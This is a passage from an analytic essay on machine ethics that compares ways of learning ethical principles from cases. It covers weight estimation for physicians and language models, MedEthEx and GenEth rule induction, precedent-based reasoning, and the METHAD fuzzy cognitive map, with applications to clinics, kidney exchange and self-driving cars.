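| Softmax, temperature 0.262 | 2% | 13% | 85% |

All three rows describe the same clinicians and verdicts. Half of these clinicians would override one step of autonomy for two steps of benefit, but a reader who learns only that autonomy has an 85% share would probably think they hardly care about a patient's benefit.

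Chandak and colleagues chose the temperature of 0.262 by simulating 500 judges with known weights, generating their answers, estimating the weights from those answers, and finding the temperature whose shares came closest to the true weights. But the simulated judges' weights always summed to 1, and the clinic weights sum to 4.5. If we scale the clinic weights down to sum to 1, the same temperature gives autonomy 48%, which is close to the 44% from simple division. The conversion thus works well for judges about as undecided as the simulated ones and exaggerates the leading principle for more decisive judges. The simulation also can't show whether real physicians weigh principles by adding them up, since the simulated judges did so by design.

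The softmax also makes transfer harder, because adding the same amount to every weight leaves the shares unchanged. Weights of 0, 0.5 and 1 produce the same shares as 1, 1.5 and 2, although the two sets predicted 38% and 62% for the same new case. A car's builders would need the original weights, not just the published shares, to work out what the physicians would say about a case with unequal gains and losses.

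### What the physicians and language models prioritised

To check whether a judge favours any principle, Chandak and colleagues fitted each judge's answers twice, once with a single weight shared by all four principles and once with four separate weights. With a single weight, the model predicts either verdict with equal probability whenever the gains and losses balance. They then tested whether the four-weight model improved the fit by more than chance would explain.

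It did for 10 of the 12 language models, for the pooled physicians and for 11 of the 25 individual physicians. The other 14 physicians may still have had definite priorities, because 50 yes-or-no answers are not much evidence for estimating four weights. The result for the language models is probably weaker than it looks, because the test counts ten answers to the same dilemma as separate pieces of evidence, though the models nearly always repeated themselves.

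| Percentage shares | Autonomy | Beneficence | Non-maleficence | Justice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 physicians, pooled | 43.7 | 28.6 | 14.8 | 12.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31.2 | 35.5 | 22.2 | 11.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 20.5 | 21.8 | 52.6 | 5.1 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 28.6 | 15.8 | 11.1 | 44.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 6.1 | 67.6 | 12.1 | 14.2 |

The physicians put autonomy first as a group, but their individual shares for it ranged from 17% to 81%. To identify unusual language models, Chandak and colleagues measured how far each physician's shares were from those of the other physicians, and flagged any model that was further out than 95% of the physicians. They flagged GPT-5.2, Grok 4, Kimi K2 and Perplexity's Sonar Pro, whose shares for autonomy were between 6.1% and 12.8%.

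The underlying weights are closer together than these large gaps suggest. We can recover the differences between the weights from the shares. If one option in a dilemma promotes autonomy and violates non-maleficence, and the other does the reverse, the physicians' weights imply that only about 64% of them would side with autonomy, even though their shares for the two principles differ by a factor of three. When autonomy and beneficence conflict in the same way, GPT-5.2's weights imply that it would side with beneficence about 78% of the time.

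GPT-5.2 was much more consistent than that, giving the same recommendation at least nine times out of ten in 80% of the dilemmas. If the four tags explained its answers well, its weights would probably be further apart, so something the tags leave out seems to decide many of the cases. It could be the size of the benefit, for example, since VALUEPRISM's tags do not distinguish a small benefit from a large one.

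The language models date from January 2026, and their profiles don't necessarily describe their successors. In July, Chandak and colleagues ran the dilemmas again with OpenAI's newer GPT-5.6 Sol. Autonomy's share doubled to 12.0%, justice's fell to 5.9%, and the model was no longer quite unusual enough to flag. Its usual recommendation differed from its predecessor's in only 6 of the 50 dilemmas.

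### How well the profiles hold up

The estimated weights depend heavily on the tags. Chandak and colleagues estimated the weights again with the second set of physicians' tags, without changing anyone's answers. They replaced an original tag only where a majority of the new annotators agreed on a different one, which happened for 38 of the 400 tags. Even so, the top principle changed for 6 of the 12 language models, and the full order of the four principles stayed the same for only 2.

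The comparison with the physicians was more robust. Gemini 3 Pro and Mistral Large remained closest to the physicians' profile, and GPT-5.2, Grok 4 and Sonar Pro remained furthest. We can therefore be more confident about which models differ most from these physicians than about which principle carries the most weight in any one model.

The statistical method also affects the physicians' own profile. Chandak and colleagues reanalyzed the same physicians' answers with a hierarchical model, which estimates each physician's weights and the group's average together, instead of adding up the votes. Autonomy's share rose from 43.7% to 55.8%, and justice's fell from 12.9% to 5.0%.

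Part of the reason is probably that pooling votes hides strong views. Suppose one physician has log-odds of 4 in favour of accepting a refusal and another has log-odds of −1. Their average is 1.5. But the first would accept 98% of the time and the second 27%, and the average of those rates, 63%, corresponds to log-odds of only about 0.5. The pooled figure of 0.5 describes how a vote among the physicians would go, while the hierarchical figure of 1.5 describes a typical physician. Both are correct, so a team that wants to reuse "the physicians' weights" has to decide which it means.

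The choice also affects which language models look unusual. Under the hierarchical model, the original four still stood out, and four more, including Claude Opus 4.5, had at least an 88% probability of lying outside the physicians' range. The claim that most language models fall within that range therefore depends on the method. Chandak and colleagues suggest that the hierarchical model draws the physicians closer together because each physician answered every dilemma only once.

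Wording mattered less. Chandak and colleagues reworded the value-laden sentences in the dilemmas they gave to three language models. The models departed from their usual answer in fewer than 9% of trials, compared with 3% when nothing had changed. When the researchers reversed the meaning, for example by making a patient prefer the other treatment, the figure rose to 23%. The models' choices therefore respond to the values in a case, though most answers stayed the same even after a reversal.

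### Asking people for their weights

Asking people how much each principle matters to them would be simpler. Page (2012), in *The four principles*, tested whether such stated weights predict people's judgements about cases. In the study, 94 first-year psychology students in Australia compared six principles, the usual four plus truth-telling and confidentiality. For each of the 15 pairs, they chose the more important principle and rated how much more important it was on a scale from 1 to 9.

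Page turned these ratings into weights with the Analytic Hierarchy Process, a standard tool for business decisions. Someone who considers autonomy twice as important as avoiding harm, and avoiding harm twice as important as benefit, should consider autonomy four times as important as benefit. The weights are then 57%, 29% and 14%. When the ratings are inconsistent, the method produces compromise weights and an inconsistency score, from 0 for perfectly consistent ratings to 1 for random ones. The recommended limit is 0.10, and the students averaged about 0.32.

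Avoiding harm had the highest average weight, 0.25, and the other principles had between 0.12 and 0.16. The students also judged how ethical an action was in four medical scenarios, including a blood transfusion for the child of Jehovah's Witnesses and a patient's wish to end their own life. Page correlated each of the six weights with the judgements in each scenario. None of the 24 correlations was significant, and the strongest was −0.17. Even in a scenario about a doctor's right to confidentiality, the judgements had a correlation of 0.07 with the weight on confidentiality.

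This is decent evidence against asking people for their weights, but it has limits. With about 90 students, a correlation must reach roughly 0.2 to be statistically significant, so the study could have missed weak relationships. Page also notes that the weights varied little from person to person, which makes any correlation harder to find. Finally, nobody rated how strongly each scenario's action affected each principle. A student who cares most about avoiding harm might approve or condemn an action depending on how much harm they think it would do.

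I suspect the lack of units is the deeper problem with stated weights.

An inferred weight always refers to one step on a tagging scale. In the clinic example, autonomy's weight is twice benefit's, so two steps of benefit balance one step of autonomy. The phrase "autonomy is twice as important as benefit" leaves out how much of each is being compared.

Page's preferred explanation is that nobody has a good account of how people use principles when they decide. Page also suggests that the details of a situation may change how much each principle counts. If so, inferred weights may also be unreliable, because the log-odds model assumes that the weights stay the same from case to case. But inferred weights can be checked directly by using them to predict verdicts on new cases and counting the errors. Page's data can't show which kind of weight predicts better, because four scenarios are too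 few to infer six weights.

### Fitted weights in a kidney exchange

Freedman and colleagues put fitted weights into an algorithm that allocates kidneys. In a kidney exchange, patients with willing but incompatible donors swap donors. Software looks for the set of swaps that gives the most patients a transplant. Several sets often tie, and the software then picks one for reasons unrelated to the patients. Exchanges also give some transplants priority, typically using weights that a committee has set.

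Freedman and colleagues first asked 100 members of the public which features an allocation policy should and should not consider. They kept the three most popular answers: age, health-related behaviour and general health. Age may have been popular partly because the survey mentioned it as an example. They gave each feature two values, such as 30 or 70 years old for age, which made eight patient profiles. Another 289 people then judged all 28 pairs of profiles.

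The Bradley–Terry model gave a score of 1 to a healthy 30-year-old who rarely drank, 0.236 to a similar patient with skin cancer in remission, and 0.003 to a 70-year-old heavy drinker with skin cancer in remission. Freedman and colleagues warn against concluding that saving the first patient is more than four times as important as saving the second. The gap between their scores means only that few people would choose to save the second patient over the first.

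They therefore used the scores only to break ties. Their algorithm first finds the largest possible number of transplants, then picks the set of that size with the highest total score. Survey respondents had never chosen between saving two patients with one profile and three with another, so their answers gave no basis for giving up a transplant.

In simulations of five years of matching, the ordinary and modified algorithms each matched about 62% of patients. The modified algorithm matched patients with the top profile nearly twice as often as those with the bottom profile. Most of the difference was among patients who were hard to match because of their own or their donor's blood type. Freedman and colleagues then replaced the scores with nearly equal ones in the same order, from 1 down to 0.993, and the results hardly changed.

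So exact weights mattered little in the exchange, but we shouldn't expect the same when several principles conflict in one case. Raising the clinic's autonomy weight from 2 to 2.6 would keep the three principles in the same order, but the score for the new case would fall from 0.5 to −0.1, and most clinicians would accept the refusal.

Freedman and colleagues present the exchange as a proof of concept and advise against using their weights for real patients. They suggest the approach for other fields, including self-driving cars, where other researchers have already collected similar judgements. This would reuse the method but not the weights, since the kidney scores describe patient profiles and do not apply to driving. Neither Freedman and colleagues nor Chandak and colleagues tested their weights in a second application.

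A single set of scores also turns a majority's preference into a fixed rule. *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (2020) points out that such an algorithm always favours the higher-scoring profile. The young patient with skin cancer in remission scored 0.236, and a healthy young patient who drank heavily scored 0.103. By the Bradley–Terry formula, about 30% of people would give the kidney to the heavy drinker, but the algorithm would always break a tie between the two in favour of the patient with cancer in remission.

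## Learning explicit rules from a few cases

Some reasonable sets of verdicts violate the log-odds model's assumption that the effects of principles add together. Anderson and colleagues argued in 2006 that weights could not express how the principles relate to each other, and they had MedEthEx, their program for cases where patients refuse treatment, learn explicit rules instead.

### Four refusals that no weights fit

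MedEthEx learned from four cases. Two of them are the religious patient with the infection and the man who has convinced himself that he doesn't have cancer. In the third, a patient turns down a drug for the symptoms of a passing virus because of false rumours that it is unsafe. In the fourth, a man with a large benign growth on his face refuses simple surgery. His doctor thinks that he is refusing because he is depressed and that the operation could transform his life.

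The table gives the difference vectors, with the right option first, so a positive number means the right option does better on that principle.

| Refused treatment | Right option | Harm | Benefit | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antibiotic, on religious grounds | Accept | −4 | −4 | +3 |
| Relief from a virus, because of rumours | Accept | 0 | −2 | +2 |
| Chemotherapy, in denial | Try again | +2 | +2 | −2 |
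| Facial surgery, in depression | Try again | 0 | +4 | −2 |

Weights that fit these verdicts must give every row a positive score. No set of positive weights can do this, because the autonomy weight would have to be more than four thirds of the sum of the harm and benefit weights to fit the antibiotic verdict, but less than that sum to fit the chemotherapy verdict.

Allowing negative weights doesn't remove the contradiction. The virus verdict requires the autonomy weight to be greater than the benefit weight, and the surgery verdict requires it to be less than twice the benefit weight, so both must be positive. Given that, the chemotherapy verdict requires the sum of the harm and benefit weights to be positive too, which leads to the same contradiction. Anderson and Anderson (2014) mention in *GenEth* that they had formally proved linear weights insufficient, and these four cases are enough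 for such a proof.

### How MedEthEx finds a rule

MedEthEx uses inductive logic programming, a kind of machine learning that looks for logical conditions separating correct examples from incorrect ones. The correct examples are the four rows of the table. The incorrect ones are the same rows with the signs reversed, because if accepting is better than trying again, trying again is not better than accepting.

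The rule consists of clauses. Each clause sets a minimum for some of the differences, and one option is preferable to another if their differences meet every minimum in at least one clause. The program looks for clauses that let in all the correct examples and none of the incorrect ones. It also keeps the minimums as loose as it can, so that the rule will cover cases nobody has judged yet. For the four refusals it found these clauses:

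- Autonomy is at least 3.
- Harm is at least −1, benefit at least −3 and autonomy at least −1.
- Harm is at least 1 and autonomy at least −2.
- Benefit is at least 3 and autonomy at least −2.

Under the combined rules, the worker should challenge a refusal only if it isn't fully autonomous and either any harm or a large benefit is at stake.

There are 18 possible cases of this dilemma, because a refusal can put no harm, some harm or severe harm at stake, and likewise for benefit, and it is either fully autonomous or not. The rule was learned from verdicts on 4 of these cases and gives an answer in all 18. For 12 of the other 14, the answer follows from the 4 verdicts by simple logic. For example, if the worker should accept a fully autonomous refusal that will probably kill the patient, the worker should also accept one that does less harm.

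The other two are guesses. In both, the refusal isn't fully autonomous and the patient faces harm, but the treatment wouldn't improve the patient's quality of life. The only similar case in the training set, the chemotherapy refusal, also had some benefit at stake. The program dropped the benefit condition because no training case ruled that out. The guesses seem sensible enough, but the word "any" in "any harm" depends on them, and no ethicist's verdict in the training set supports it.

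The proof against weights is also limited, because it depends on the scale. Full autonomy adds only one point, which is little to weigh against a patient's death. Suppose annotators scored accepting a fully autonomous refusal at +6 instead of +2, raising the autonomy difference in the antibiotic case to 7. Weights of 10 for harm, 5 for benefit and 9 for autonomy would then give −40 − 20 + 63 = +3, and the worker would accept the refusal. These weights give the same answer as MedEthEx's rule in all 18 cases.

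So no weights on the Andersons' scale fit all four verdicts, but adding weighted values on a different scale might still reproduce ethicists' judgments. Rules depend less on getting the scale right. Whether a clause applies depends only on which side of a cut-off a case falls, so it would work equally well if full autonomy counted as 3 or as 7.

### GenEth and the six driving cases

MedEthEx started with three principles and a fixed scale for each. Its successor, GenEth, starts without either and builds both from an ethicist's answers about cases. The ethicist enters the cases one at a time, names the features that matter in each and says how strongly each option has them.

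Anderson and Anderson illustrate this with a car that can take control from its driver. They use five principles: preventing collisions (meaning damage to vehicles), staying in lane, respecting the driver's autonomy, keeping to the speed limit, and preventing imminent harm to people. As before, the numbers are the right action's tags minus the other action's tags.

| Situation | Right action | Collision | Lane | Autonomy | Speed | Harm prevention |
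|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Driver moves into a clear lane to avoid an object | Leave the driver in control | 0 | 0 | +2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2. Driver weaves in and out of the lane with nothing ahead | Take control | 0 | +2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3. Driver speeds to take a passenger to hospital | Leave the driver in control | 0 | 0 | +2 | −2 | +2 |
| 4. Driver brakes for a hay bale with a vehicle close behind | Take control | +1 | 0 | −2 | 0 | +4 |
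| 5. Driver greatly exceeds the speed limit for no apparent reason | Take control | 0 | 0 | −2 | +4 | 0 |
| 6. Driver is about to hit a person and hasn't braked | Take control | 0 | 0 | −2 | 0 | +2 |

GenEth begins with a rule in which every minimum is at its lowest possible value, so each action counts as preferable to the other. When the ethicist enters case 1, the program adds the reversed case, in which autonomy is −2, and the rule has to exclude it. Raising the minimum for autonomy from −2 to −1 is enough, so the rule becomes "autonomy is at least −1".

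Case 2, the weaving driver, contradicts this rule, because taking control is the right choice even though autonomy is −2. GenEth starts again from the loosest rule and raises the minimums until the rule excludes both reversed cases. The resulting clause requires at least −1 on both lane and autonomy. It covers case 1 but not case 2, so GenEth adds another clause, "lane is at least 1", to cover case 2.

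Case 3 introduces speed and harm prevention as new principles, but the existing rule already gives the right answer, so GenEth changes it only when it reaches the hay-bale case. In that case, if the driver brakes, the vehicle behind will run into the car, and the ethicist considers the danger serious enough to need a wider scale for harm. Leaving the driver in control would still satisfy the clause about lane and autonomy, so GenEth adds the condition that harm prevention must be at least −3 to that clause. It also adds a new clause about collisions to cover the hay-bale case.

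After all six cases, one action is preferable to another if any of these clauses holds:

1. Lane is at least 1.
2. Collision is at least 1.
3. Harm prevention is at least 1.
4. Speed is at least 1 and harm prevention is at least −1.
5. Lane, autonomy, speed and harm prevention are each at least −1.

Anderson and Anderson value such rules partly because an auditor can trace each clause to the cases behind it. They preferred inductive logic programming to support vector machines, a statistical method whose results are hard to explain, and to decision trees, which covered fewer new cases. But in their own tracing, they match clause 4 to case 1 and clause 5 to case 5, which is the wrong way round. Clause 4 can't apply to case 1, where the speed difference is 0, and clause 5 can't apply to case 5, where the autonomy difference is −2. The mistake doesn't affect the rule, but an auditor who followed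 the published matching would look up the wrong case for either clause.

### Weights that fit the same six cases

Nothing in the six driving cases requires a rule. Take weights of 1 for collision, 2 for lane, 1 for autonomy, 1 for speed and 2 for harm prevention:

| Case | Weighted sum | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Clear lane | 2 | +2 |
| 2. Weaving | 4 − 2 | +2 |
| 3. Hospital | 2 − 2 + 4 | +4 |
| 4. Hay bale | 1 − 2 + 8 | +7 |
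| 5. Speeding | −2 + 4 | +2 |
| 6. Person ahead | −2 + 4 | +2 |

Every score is positive, so the weights reproduce every verdict. The medical cases ruled out weights on their scale, but that result doesn't carry over to driving.

The rule and the weights can give different answers on cases nobody has judged. Suppose a pedestrian steps out and the car can avoid them only by crossing the lane marking. Compared with crossing, staying in lane scores 2 higher on lane and 4 lower on harm prevention, and the two options are otherwise equal. Under clause 1, staying in lane is preferable because its advantage on lane is at least 1, but under clause 3, crossing is preferable because its advantage on harm prevention is at least 1, so the rule ranks each action above the other. The weights give staying in lane a score of 4 − 8 = −4, so the car should cross the marking.

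GenEth starts with a rule that prefers every action to every other, which is meant to express that all actions are equally good. By the same reading, the finished rule rates hitting the pedestrian and crossing the marking as equally good. Anyone would reject that, but the six cases don't rule it out, because staying in lane never conflicts with preventing harm in them. The conflict is also missing from the two new driving questions in the Andersons' later test with ethicists.

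The rule's preference is not transitive even when only one principle is at stake, although Anderson and Anderson describe it as transitive. Suppose three actions differ only in harm prevention, with tags of +1, 0 and −1. Clause 5 allows a loss of one point, so the best action ties with the middle one, and the middle one ties with the worst. But the best action beats the worst, because they differ by two points, more than clause 5 allows. A car that sorts its options with this rule could get different results depending on which pair it compares first.

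They would reply that the rule is provisional and that more cases will refine it. That is true, but the choice of case matters. Suppose an ethicist confirms that the car should cross the marking to spare the pedestrian. GenEth raises a minimum only as far as it must, so it could simply add "harm prevention is at least −3" to clause 1. Staying in lane would then still pass when it loses 3 points of harm prevention. A verdict on a milder conflict, where staying in lane loses only one point, would raise the minimum to 0 and settle the worse cases as well. A program could also easily list every pair of actions in which the rule ranks each above the other, and the ethicist could review that list before anybody builds the car.

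### When two verdicts contradict each other

If two cases have identical tags but opposite verdicts, neither rules nor weights can fit both. GenEth detects such conflicts and lets the ethicist change one of the verdicts, widen a scale, or name a feature that distinguishes the cases.

*GENETH*, Anderson and Anderson's earlier paper on the same program, shows how this works for a system that reminds patients to take their medication. When a patient refuses, the system can either notify an overseer or do nothing. It should notify the overseer in the first case, where the patient will come to harm without the drug, but not in the second, where the drug would only make the patient a little more comfortable. The program so far represents only harm and benefit, and from these cases it generates a proposed duty to minimise benefit. The ethicist rejects this and explains that the patient's autonomy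 matters too.

In the next case, the drug would eliminate a patient's debilitating symptoms. Notifying the overseer is right this time, but the tags are the same as for the patient who would be a little more comfortable. The ethicist resolves the contradiction by widening the benefit scale, so that a large benefit counts as 2 and a small one as 1. In a later case, a patient who would benefit only slightly doesn't answer the reminder at all. The overseer should be notified, but the tags again match an earlier case with the opposite verdict. The benefit is small in both cases, so the ethicist adds a new feature, interaction with the patient, to distinguish them.

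GenEth's greatest strength is that it exposes conflicting verdicts. A statistical method would have averaged them and hidden the difference between silence and refusal. GenEth also catches the fault that VALUEPRISM's coarse tags cause.

An ethicist can nearly always find some difference between two cases, so if every contradiction leads to a new feature, the rule will end up consistent whether or not the verdicts were wise. It would help to check whether each new feature also changes the verdict in other cases. If it explains only one awkward verdict, it was probably added just to justify that verdict. A patient's silence plausibly does matter in other cases, since an unresponsive patient may be unconscious.

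The procedure also assumes that contradictory answers have a meaningful explanation, but often they don't. GenEth would require an explanation every time someone in the kidney studies changed their answer about the same two patients. Alcaraz, Knoks and Streit note in *Estimating Weights of Reasons Using Metaheuristics* that someone has to remove inconsistencies before using inductive logic programming. Their own method searches for weights by trial and error and handles bad labels much better. They tested it on computer-generated cases, giving each training case a 40% chance of having its correct answer replaced at random. The learned weights still predicted at least 90% of new cases correctly. Some of this accuracy came from the structure of the cases, which the researchers supplied, because giving every consideration the same weight already predicted 62 to 73% correctly.

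The Andersons avoid most of the noise by learning only from cases on which ethicists agree, and they think machines shouldn't make decisions where ethicists disagree. Leaving out divisive dilemmas, like many of those in VALUEPRISM, keeps the training set small.

### The tired driver under two rules

The Andersons reused MedEthEx's method to produce GenEth's driving rule, but carried over none of MedEthEx's clauses. In MedEthEx's clinical rule, a patient's fully autonomous refusal overrides everything else, whereas GenEth's rule lets the driver's autonomy win only when no other principle loses more than a point or so.

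When the tired but clear-headed driver declines to stop, the medical rule accepts the refusal. Under GenEth's third clause, the car should ask again, because that does better on preventing harm. A team that borrowed the medical rule would therefore build a car that behaves differently from one built on the driving rule.

The two rules aren't quite comparable. GenEth learned its rule from cases about taking control of a car, which intrudes on a driver far more than repeating a question does, though that should strengthen the case for merely asking. More importantly, MedEthEx's harm tag, unlike GenEth's, doesn't cover strangers, yet the medical rule still gives an answer.

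### What a precedent settles

Judges in common-law countries face a similar problem. Horty (2025) studies how earlier decisions bind later courts but still leave them free to deal with new situations. In *Constraint and Freedom in the Common Law* (2015), he argues that courts build up a shared ranking of reasons, one decision at a time, more than they make and modify rules.

Canavotto gives the formal definition. A case consists of its facts, the rule the court applied and the outcome. Some facts favour the winning side and others favour the losing side. The decision ranks one reason above another if two conditions hold:

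- The weaker reason consists only of facts that favoured the losing side and were present in the case.
- The stronger reason favours the winning side and includes everything the court relied on.

Suppose we treat as a precedent a case in which a driver was weaving, and staying in lane outweighed the driver's autonomy. That decision ranks lane-keeping above autonomy, but it doesn't rank lane-keeping against a pedestrian's safety, because no pedestrian was in danger. If a pedestrian steps out in a later case, the precedent doesn't settle whether to stay in lane, and whoever decides adds a new entry to the ranking.

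GenEth treats the same gap in the opposite way, because a clause sets no condition on a principle unless a case has shown that the principle matters to it. The case of the weaving driver produced the clause "lane is at least 1" with no condition about harm, so the clause applies even when a pedestrian will be hit. On Horty's account, a case does not rank a principle that was absent from it.

This is a good test for applying a clinic's verdict to a car. In the antibiotic case, a fully autonomous choice outranks severe harm to the person choosing. If the tired driver is alone on an empty road, the same reasons apply, and a car builder who accepts the clinic's authority should respect the driver's refusal. If there is other traffic, there is a reason the clinic never considered, so the precedent doesn't bind and the builder has to decide the case afresh.

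Because of this caution, many cases remain undecided. A court can hear arguments before it extends the ranking, but a car must act within seconds. The definition also treats each fact as either present or absent, so slight harm and severe harm would have to be separate facts. *Towards a generalized Reason model* (Thoelke, 2024) proposes Horty's model as a way for AI systems to acquire norms, combining the transparency of written rules with the convenience of learning from cases. For a car, the model might serve best as a check on a learned rule. The rule would decide the cases where the precedents bind, and the rest would go to a person while the car is still being designed.

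### The case against learning from intuition

The most direct criticism of the Andersons came in 2018 from Hooker and Kim, in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*. They object to relying on ethicists' intuitions at all. They say that an intuition isn't an argument, and that experiments have shown irrelevant details can sway people's moral intuitions. They doubt that professional ethicists do any better, though they concede that the review they cite compares ethicists' beliefs with their behaviour and doesn't test their intuitions directly. They also reject the idea that machines should stay out of disputed cases, since not choosing is also a choice.

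Hooker and Kim also object to how autonomy is scored. If a company can please 10,000 shareholders by giving false testimony that sends an innocent manager to prison, and each shareholder gains one point of benefit, the violation of the manager's autonomy has to score −10,001 to outweigh the benefit. With a single shareholder, −2 would be enough. They see no reason why the value of the manager's autonomy should depend on how many people would profit from ignoring it.

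This is a strong objection to adding up weighted points across people, but the Andersons' rules don't add points. Suppose that framing the manager scores −2 on autonomy and leaving her alone scores +2, a difference of 4. MedEthEx's first clause requires only that the difference in autonomy be at least 3, so leaving her alone is preferable whether there is one shareholder or 10,000. Framing her fails every clause, because none allows a loss of 4 on autonomy. Nobody trained MedEthEx for corporate fraud, and a different rule could get this case wrong, but a cut-off can protect a person, which Hooker and Kim's arithmetic doesn't take into account.

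Their alternative is to test the reasons behind an action. Stealing a watch because you can get away with it fails the test. If everyone stole for that reason, the shop would lock up its watches and nobody would get away with it. An action also violates someone's autonomy if it interferes with their plans. If you plan to cross the road once no cars are coming, someone who drags you back from an empty road violates your autonomy, but someone who pulls you out of the path of a car you hadn't seen does not, because you never planned to cross in front of one.

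The best reply on intuition is that Hooker and Kim also need human judgement. In one of their examples, an ambulance driver turns on the siren to get to a meeting with the boss on time. If the reason is "I'm late for my boss and the traffic is heavy", the action passes their test, because the situation is too rare for anyone to crack down on it. If the reason is "it's really important to be on time", it fails. They argue that the broader description is the true one and call this a question of fact. Perhaps it is, but somebody still has to answer it for every rule in the machine, and two careful people might well disagree. The Andersons at least put their judgements in a table where anyone can dispute them.

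Hooker and Kim's most damaging point concerns the medication reminder. The Andersons' tags assume that notifying the overseer violates the patient's autonomy. Hooker and Kim looked for a justification in the medical ethics book the Andersons relied on, and found only its authors' opinion. They argue that notifying doesn't stop the patient from doing anything. The patient may want to keep the overseer from knowing, but they don't count that wish as a plan. Even if notifying led to the loss of some privilege, it wouldn't violate the autonomy of a patient who had agreed to that arrangement beforehand.

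Their narrow idea of autonomy is disputable, since many people would feel overridden by a machine that reported them against their wishes. But GenEth can't settle the matter. If the ethicist changed that tag to 0, leaving the patient alone would have nothing in its favour, and the program would prompt the ethicist for a new feature to explain the verdict but never flag the verdict itself as a possible mistake.

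## Letting circumstances change the weights

With fixed weights, one step of autonomy counts the same in every case. Holists about reasons, of whom Jonathan Dancy is the best known, hold instead that the rest of the situation can change how much a fact counts and even which option it favours.

A patient's refusal, for example, is normally a reason to stop offering a drug. But suppose a woman with recurring mania asked her doctors, while she was well, to keep treating her if she later refused her medicine. Her refusal is then a sign that an episode has begun, so it counts in favour of treatment.

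An opponent can reply that the real reason was the patient's considered wish, not the refusal itself, and that this wish counts equally in both cases. This reply works here, but each new exception makes the description of the real reason longer, and annotators can't tag a case with a reason that nobody has finished describing.

Alcaraz and colleagues adopt a moderate position from the philosopher Chris Tucker. On this view, every reason has a default weight that doesn't depend on context. Its weight in a particular case may differ from the default, but only because of a modifier we can name.

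If extreme holism is right, a weight learned in a clinic is no guide for a car that has to make the same trade-off. Under the moderate view, the default weight might carry over, provided the car's builders know which modifiers are present on the road.

### How METHAD combines the facts of a case

METHAD, the program by Meier and colleagues that advises whether to treat a patient, is a fuzzy cognitive map. This is a network of labelled nodes joined by positive or negative connections of different strengths. METHAD has 21 nodes and 54 connections. Facts about the patient feed into nodes for beneficence, non-maleficence and autonomy, and these feed into a recommendation between 0 (strongly against treatment) and 1 (strongly in favour).

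Several of the facts are modifiers, which affect how much other considerations should count but are not themselves reasons for or against treatment. For example, whether a patient would prefer a longer life or a more comfortable one affects how much an extra year should count. Other modifiers are the patient's capacity to decide, which METHAD records on four levels, and how closely an advance directive fits the present situation.

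At each step, a node multiplies every incoming value by the strength of the connection it came through, adds the results, and uses an S-shaped curve to convert the total to a number between 0 and 1. It passes that number on, and the process repeats until the values settle.

The curve makes the effect of one fact depend on the others. The logistic curve, a common choice, turns totals of 0, 2 and 4 into 0.50, 0.88 and 0.98. Suppose full capacity adds 2 to the autonomy node's total and being an adult adds another 2. Starting from a total of 0, capacity raises the node's value by 0.38, and adulthood then raises it by only 0.10. Adulthood therefore matters less for a patient who clearly has capacity, although the strength of its connection hasn't changed. A single node can shrink a fact's effect but can't reverse it, because the curve always rises. A reversal like the one in the mania example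 would need more than one path through the network.

Meier and colleagues chose this design as a compromise between logical rules and a deep neural network. They thought logical rules would become long and convoluted with so many interacting factors. A deep neural network would have needed far more cases, and nobody could have identified which part of it represented autonomy.

Ethicists on the team advised on which nodes to connect, and a genetic algorithm found the strengths of the connections. The algorithm starts with random sets of strengths and keeps those that produce recommendations closest to the ethicists' answers. It combines these into new sets, makes occasional random changes, and repeats until the results stop improving.

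### METHAD's results and its mistake about refusals

Meier and colleagues had only 69 cases, so they used three-fold cross-validation. They trained on two thirds of the cases and tested on the remaining third, using three different splits with the same mix of case types. They trained ten models on each split because the genetic algorithm depends partly on chance. They counted any output of 0.5 or more as advice to treat. By that measure, the models agreed with the ethicists on 92% of the training cases and 75% of the test cases.

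A gap this large is unsurprising, because each model had 54 connection strengths to set from about 46 cases and some altered copies, and could easily fit peculiarities of those cases. The percentages are crude, since an output of 0.45 counts as wrong if the ethicists' answer was 0.6, while 0.55 counts as right if their answer was 1. But the average distance from the ethicists' answers also doubled, from 0.11 in training to 0.23 in testing.

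Agreement on the test cases was highest for refusals of treatment, at 92%. It was 60% for requests for futile treatment and 27% for mental health, although there were only three mental health cases.

Refusals were originally METHAD's biggest problem. When a fully competent patient refused a highly beneficial treatment, METHAD's score for treating them anyway was 0.3 to 0.6 higher than the ethicists' score. If the ethicists' score was 0.1, for example, METHAD's would have been between 0.4 and 0.7, and a score of 0.5 or more is advice to treat the patient against their will.

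Meier (2026) explains in *Large Language Models versus Fuzzy Cognitive Maps for Solving Moral Dilemmas* that most patients want treatments that would help them a lot, so autonomy and benefit favoured the same option in the vast majority of training cases. The algorithm couldn't learn that autonomy should take priority when the two conflict until the team added variations of cases in which autonomy was the deciding factor. In one example the team published, a life-saving treatment is refused. Its score rises sharply at first because of the medical benefit, then falls as the refusal takes effect, and METHAD advises against treating.

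The repair worked because the ethicists already knew the right answer and recognised the mistake. A car's builders may have no settled answer to check against. They should also keep all copies of a case together, in either the training set or the test set. Otherwise, a test case may closely match a training case, which would make the test result look too good.

Meier also discusses a 2023 test in which researchers gave ChatGPT the case of a woman in labour who refuses a caesarean section, even though a complication could endanger her and the baby. ChatGPT's answer implied that overriding her refusal for her own sake was ethically the same as overriding it for the baby's. Meier calls this a grave mistake, because harm to a dependent third party may outweigh a refusal that would otherwise be decisive.

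The tired driver raises the same problem, since the refusal should count for less if other people are on the road. METHAD would help little here because it evaluates each case only at the level of the individual patient. That may be one reason it agreed with the ethicists on only 68% of its test cases about pregnancy, abortion and the beginning of life.

### Reasons, amplifiers, attenuators and undercutters

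Alcaraz and colleagues explicitly distinguish reasons from modifiers. In their graphs, a reason counts for or against an option and has a default weight. An amplifier increases a reason's weight, an attenuator reduces it, and an undercutter cancels it. Modifiers can also act on other modifiers. The program starts with the considerations that nothing else affects and works from there to the final weight of each reason.

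In their example, you have a piece of cake that you promised your mother you would eat yourself (weight 2) and that you would enjoy (2). Your niece is hungry (3) and would enjoy it too (2), but she stole a toy earlier today, which is a reason against giving it to her (3). Eating the cake scores 2 + 2 = 4 and giving it away scores 3 + 2 − 3 = 2, so you should eat it.

Now suppose that your mother releases you from the promise. This undercuts the first reason, and the score for eating the cake falls to 2. Your niece also sincerely regrets the theft. Her regret is an attenuator of strength 2, so it reduces the reason against giving her the cake from 3 to 1, and that option now scores 4. The verdict has reversed, although neither the release nor the regret is itself a reason to give anyone cake. Either alone would have produced a tie.

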